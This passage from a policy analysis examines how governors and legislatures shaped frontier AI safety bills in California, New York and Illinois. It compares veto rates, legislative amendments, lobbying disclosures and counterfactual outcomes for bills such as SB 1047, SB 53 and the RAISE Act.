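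The big majorities may overstate how much legislators wanted the stronger bills. Hochul vetoed 140 bills in 2025, and 60-odd of those had passed unanimously, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). A legislator who expects the governor to block or soften a bill can vote for it with little political risk, please the voters who want it, and leave her to disappoint them. Some of the members who voted for the RAISE Act in June may have been content with the December version. Bores and Gounardes plainly weren't, since they held out for more than Hochul first offered.

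### How often do these governors say no?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was not rare. He vetoed nearly 16 per cent of the bills he received in 2024, and about 18 per cent of those passed in the session's final days (CalMatters, 2025). His rate over seven years was 14 per cent, based on yearly totals in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025). California governors averaged 17.4 per cent over 42 years, according to *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025). Arnold Schwarzenegger's rate reached 35 per cent.

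| Governor and period | Bills | Vetoed | Amended after passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, 2024 | 1,206 | 189 (15.7%) | Not possible |
| Newsom, 2025 | 917 | 123 (13.4%) | Not possible |
| Newsom, 2019 to 2025 | 6,641 | 931 (14.0%) | Not possible |
| Hochul, 2025 | 856 | 140 (16.4%) | 88 (10.3%) |

By the start of 2024, Hochul had amended about one bill in seven, by Bragg and Mellins' count. They suggest that she had vetoed slightly fewer bills than her predecessors because she amended so many. In 2025 she amended only about one in ten but vetoed more than usual, so she still blocked or changed 27 per cent of the bills legislators passed.

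About one in four bills that reached Hochul's desk in 2025 were therefore vetoed or changed, compared with roughly one in seven for Newsom. But these averages are a poor guide to frontier AI bills. Most bills have no organised opponents, so the rate for disputed ones must be higher. Hochul cited a lack of money in about half of her vetoes, which was not her complaint about the RAISE Act. The figures also count every amendment equally, whether it corrected a date or replaced an entire bill.

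Veto rates also miss anticipated reactions, so we have to look at what legislators did first.

### What happened before the bills reached a governor

Far more bills die in the legislature than on the governor's desk. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) counted 13,375 bills introduced in New York. Of these, 1,701 passed both chambers, and the governor vetoed 243 of those. Legislators stopped 48 bills for every one she vetoed. That ratio exaggerates the legislators' importance, since they introduce many bills they don't expect to pass. Even so, looking only at vetoes misses most of the decisions.

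The frontier bills that survived also changed along the way.

| Bill | Main changes before passage | What the governor did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Lost its new regulator and perjury penalty; audits moved earlier | Vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Lost its audits, most early reports of theft, and larger fines | Signed it as passed |
| SB 813 | Lost a legal shield for developers and a new state commission | Signed it as passed |
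| RAISE Act | Sponsors revised drafts after talks with companies | Had the text replaced, then accepted additions |
| SB 315 | Gained auditor qualifications and fees; main duties delayed | Signed it as passed |

By this measure, the legislatures decided more than the governors, who signed three of the five bills without changing them. In the clearest case, SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill before Newsom signed it.

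The RAISE Act also changed before anyone voted on it. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a draft about a year before Hochul's decision and a second one before he introduced the bill. Some of them sent detailed comments. He said that venture capital groups in California "decided to not engage in real red lines back and forth" and later paid to kill the bill. They may have thought the governor would be easier to persuade than the sponsor, though Bores said it was because they had lost the argument.

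SB 813, the California law on voluntary outside checks of AI models, took more than a year to pass. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how legislators changed it. At first, the Attorney General would have licensed private organisations to certify models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption and gave the licensing to a new state commission. Later they dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency, which has until January 2028 to set up the system.

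Developers would have liked the presumption, so we can't treat every provision that disappears in the legislature as a victory for industry lobbyists.

The same caution applies to bills that died. At least three frontier bills died in the legislature across California, New York and Illinois, while the five in the table reached a governor.

- In Illinois, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to committee. This was the bill with a liability shield that OpenAI had supported.
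- Mary Edly-Allen's first, stricter Illinois bill gave way to SB 315.
- In New York, Gounardes's bill on minimum standards for safety frameworks was in committee in May 2026, with no reported vote since.

No California frontier bill appears on this list, but the number of dead bills is probably higher in all three states. Journalists rarely cover a bill that dies in its first committee, and California's appropriations committees kill hundreds a year without giving reasons. Of the three known cases, the first was a defeat for OpenAI, the second was a compromise, and the third has no public explanation. These cases are not evidence that companies use committees to quietly kill safety bills, but companies that did this well would leave little public evidence of it.

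Broader AI bills have failed both in the legislature and at the governor's desk. MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* reports that in 2025, Connecticut legislators again failed to pass a bill on algorithmic discrimination, Texas legislators scaled theirs back, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one legislators there had passed.

### Whom did the companies lobby?

California's lobbying disclosures mostly don't show whether companies focused on legislators or on the governor, because a company can list a bill's number without saying whom it lobbied.

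California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024) collects state filings that mention SB 1327, a proposed tax on large technology companies to pay for local news. In this sample, twelve filings for July to September 2024 also mention SB 1047.

| Whom the filing names for SB 1047 | Filings | Who filed them |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's office and legislature | 1 | Ballard Partners, for Amazon |
| Legislature only | 2 | Campbell Strategy & Advocacy, for Amazon; Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, for the Chamber of Progress |
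| Nobody; the filing gives only the bill's number | 9 | Meta, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and others |

The sample is small and leaves out companies that ignored the news tax, but it shows that the forms reveal little. Three quarters of the filings list no target for the bill, including the one from Meta, one of the bill's main opponents.

Ballard's filings are the most informative. In the spring of 2024, the firm reported lobbying the governor's office for Amazon only about alcohol. In the summer quarter it added SB 1047 and five other bills, as we would expect if Amazon turned to Newsom as the bills approached his desk. But the firm reported the same list for October to December, after he had vetoed SB 1047, so it may have just copied the description from the previous form. Its fee was $60,000 a quarter for everything on the list, and the share for SB 1047 is unknown.

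We also can't use the dates of California's lobbying reports to separate lobbying of the legislature from lobbying of the governor. Each report covers three months, and the summer quarter of 2024 included both the end of the legislative session and the month Newsom had to sign or veto bills.

Total spending figures are even less useful for separating lobbying of the governor from lobbying of the legislature. Companies, unions and others spent nearly $168 million on lobbying in California that quarter, a record, according to CalMatters. Google spent almost $11 million, but $9.75 million of that went to two groups that advertised against the proposals to make technology companies pay for news, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). The remaining $1 million or so covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies,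 and Google gave no breakdown. The Los Angeles Times found that Google and Facebook together had spent nearly $800,000 earlier in the year on SB 1047 and dozens of other subjects, but that figure doesn't separate the governor from the legislature either.

Wiener told LAist that Google's work against SB 1047 in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. If he is right, one of the bill's leading opponents did not try very hard to beat it in the legislature. Google may have cared more about the news bills, or it may have expected Newsom to veto SB 1047.

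The evidence for SB 53 consists of one lobbying figure and one letter. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which does not break the sum down by who was lobbied. Lehane addressed OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom alone, a month before the legislature voted, so at least one company was lobbying the governor while the bill was still in the legislature. We could not tell from exact dates alone whom a company was trying to persuade.

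New York's records have the same gap. Transformer's total for the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts doesn't separate Hochul's office from the legislature. The bill's dates are more helpful. Legislators passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, so anyone who lobbied on it between then and December was trying to influence Hochul or the few people negotiating with her. The network began its Google ads against the bill in late June.

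We therefore can't determine from the disclosures which branch received more attention from lobbyists in California. The New York disclosures are consistent with a campaign that focused on the governor after failing to persuade legislators.

### Lobbying is a cause and the governor's desk is a place

Lobbying is one possible cause of a change to a bill, and the governor's desk is one place where the change can happen, so the question compares two different kinds of thing. Lobbying can lead to a veto, and a governor's preferences can lead to an amendment in committee.

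Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had put heavy pressure on the sponsors during the talks over the chapter amendment. By his account, Hochul's office insisted on California's text while investors attacked the stronger bill from outside. The decision was made at her desk either way, but its cause was lobbying if the investors persuaded her and her own judgement if she wanted California's text anyway.

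Companies can also press both branches with the same argument. In 2025, technology firms warned California's politicians that strict AI rules would drive the companies out of the state. Activists told Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, that the tactic appeared to have worked both on some politicians, who weakened their proposals, and on Newsom, who vetoed a bill on chatbots for children.

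Where the lobbying happens still matters, because the same pressure can fail in the legislature and succeed at the governor's desk, or the reverse. A governor is one person, takes the blame for the whole state's economy, and in New York negotiates in private with a handful of people. A committee chair can stop a bill just as quietly, but the sponsors of the frontier bills had already got them past the chairs. By then, the governor was the last person the industry could hope to persuade.

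### Four counterfactuals

For each bill, I ask what would probably have happened if the governor had been content with the stronger version. I rate the support for each answer as strong if documents or named participants back each step of the reasoning, moderate if an important step rests on inference, and weak if the evidence points the other way.

The legislature had already passed SB 1047, so the governor's signature would have made it law. The evidence for that is strong, but the evidence that a different governor would have signed is only moderate. Any Democrat in the job would have heard from the same investors and members of Congress, and the Democratic governors of Colorado and Connecticut were also wary of AI rules that year. Newsom himself might have signed it two years later, since *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes his September 2026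 order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

The bill may have passed comfortably partly because its opponents expected a veto. If companies had known that the governor would sign, they would have had strong reason to fight harder in the Assembly, where they needed eight more members.

Moderate evidence suggests that SB 53's yearly audits would have had a better chance of surviving if Newsom had promised in July 2025 to sign the bill with them. Encode, a co-sponsor that wanted a strong law, told CalMatters before the signing that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener had also built the July version around a report by Newsom's experts, which had "perhaps" given Wiener the green light, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Both suggest that legislators wrote the bill with Newsom in mind. But Encode didn't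 say which amendments it meant, and companies were asking legislators directly for a weaker bill, so legislators might have dropped the audits for the companies' sake whatever Newsom promised.

If Hochul had signed the RAISE Act without asking for changes, New York would have a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The evidence for this is strong, because the bill had already passed, people who saw her redline described what it removed, and Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors could not persuade her office.

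Another governor facing the same lobbying, with the same California law to copy, might also have wanted changes. But probably not every plausible governor would have replaced the whole text, including wording that the local trade group reportedly preferred to keep. Governor Newsom of California also influenced the result, because Hochul could not have copied SB 53 if he had vetoed it.

Pritzker signed the stronger version of SB 315, so the test here is instead whether he could have weakened it by using an amendatory veto to remove the audits. Legislators had passed the bill with far more votes than they needed to override him, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The claim that the governor decided this bill therefore has weak support. Still, he might have won some changes if he had been determined, since legislators who vote for a bill don't always vote to override a veto, as New York's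 record shows.

### Why a willing governor is not enough

All four counterfactuals concern bills that legislators had already written. In his last months in office, Newsom wanted a law, but no bill had passed.

By November 2026, Governor Newsom was asking for stricter rules than those in SB 53. He could have called a special session but did not, because legislative leaders had not agreed to take part. "I want to do something that actually would produce a result," he said in remarks reported by Focal News. He had been able to veto SB 1047 on his own in 2024, but enacting a similar bill required a majority in both chambers.

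A veto player's agreement is necessary for a new law but not sufficient. Governors can keep the law as it is or, in New York, pull a passed bill back towards what they want, but they can't make legislators pass one. They look so powerful in the history of frontier AI bills because legislatures have mostly sent strict bills to cautious governors, who could use their power to block or weaken them.

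The special session is an imperfect test. Newsom could have summoned legislators anyway and let them refuse in public, so he may have wanted the rules less than he said, or he may have wanted to avoid an embarrassing failure at the end of his term. We also don't know whether the leaders opposed his proposals. Their members introduced more than a dozen AI bills as soon as the new legislature met, and the speaker co-authored one. The leaders may have preferred to wait a few weeks for a new legislature and a new governor.

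Delay still has a downside. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom wanted a special session partly because its laws could take effect immediately.
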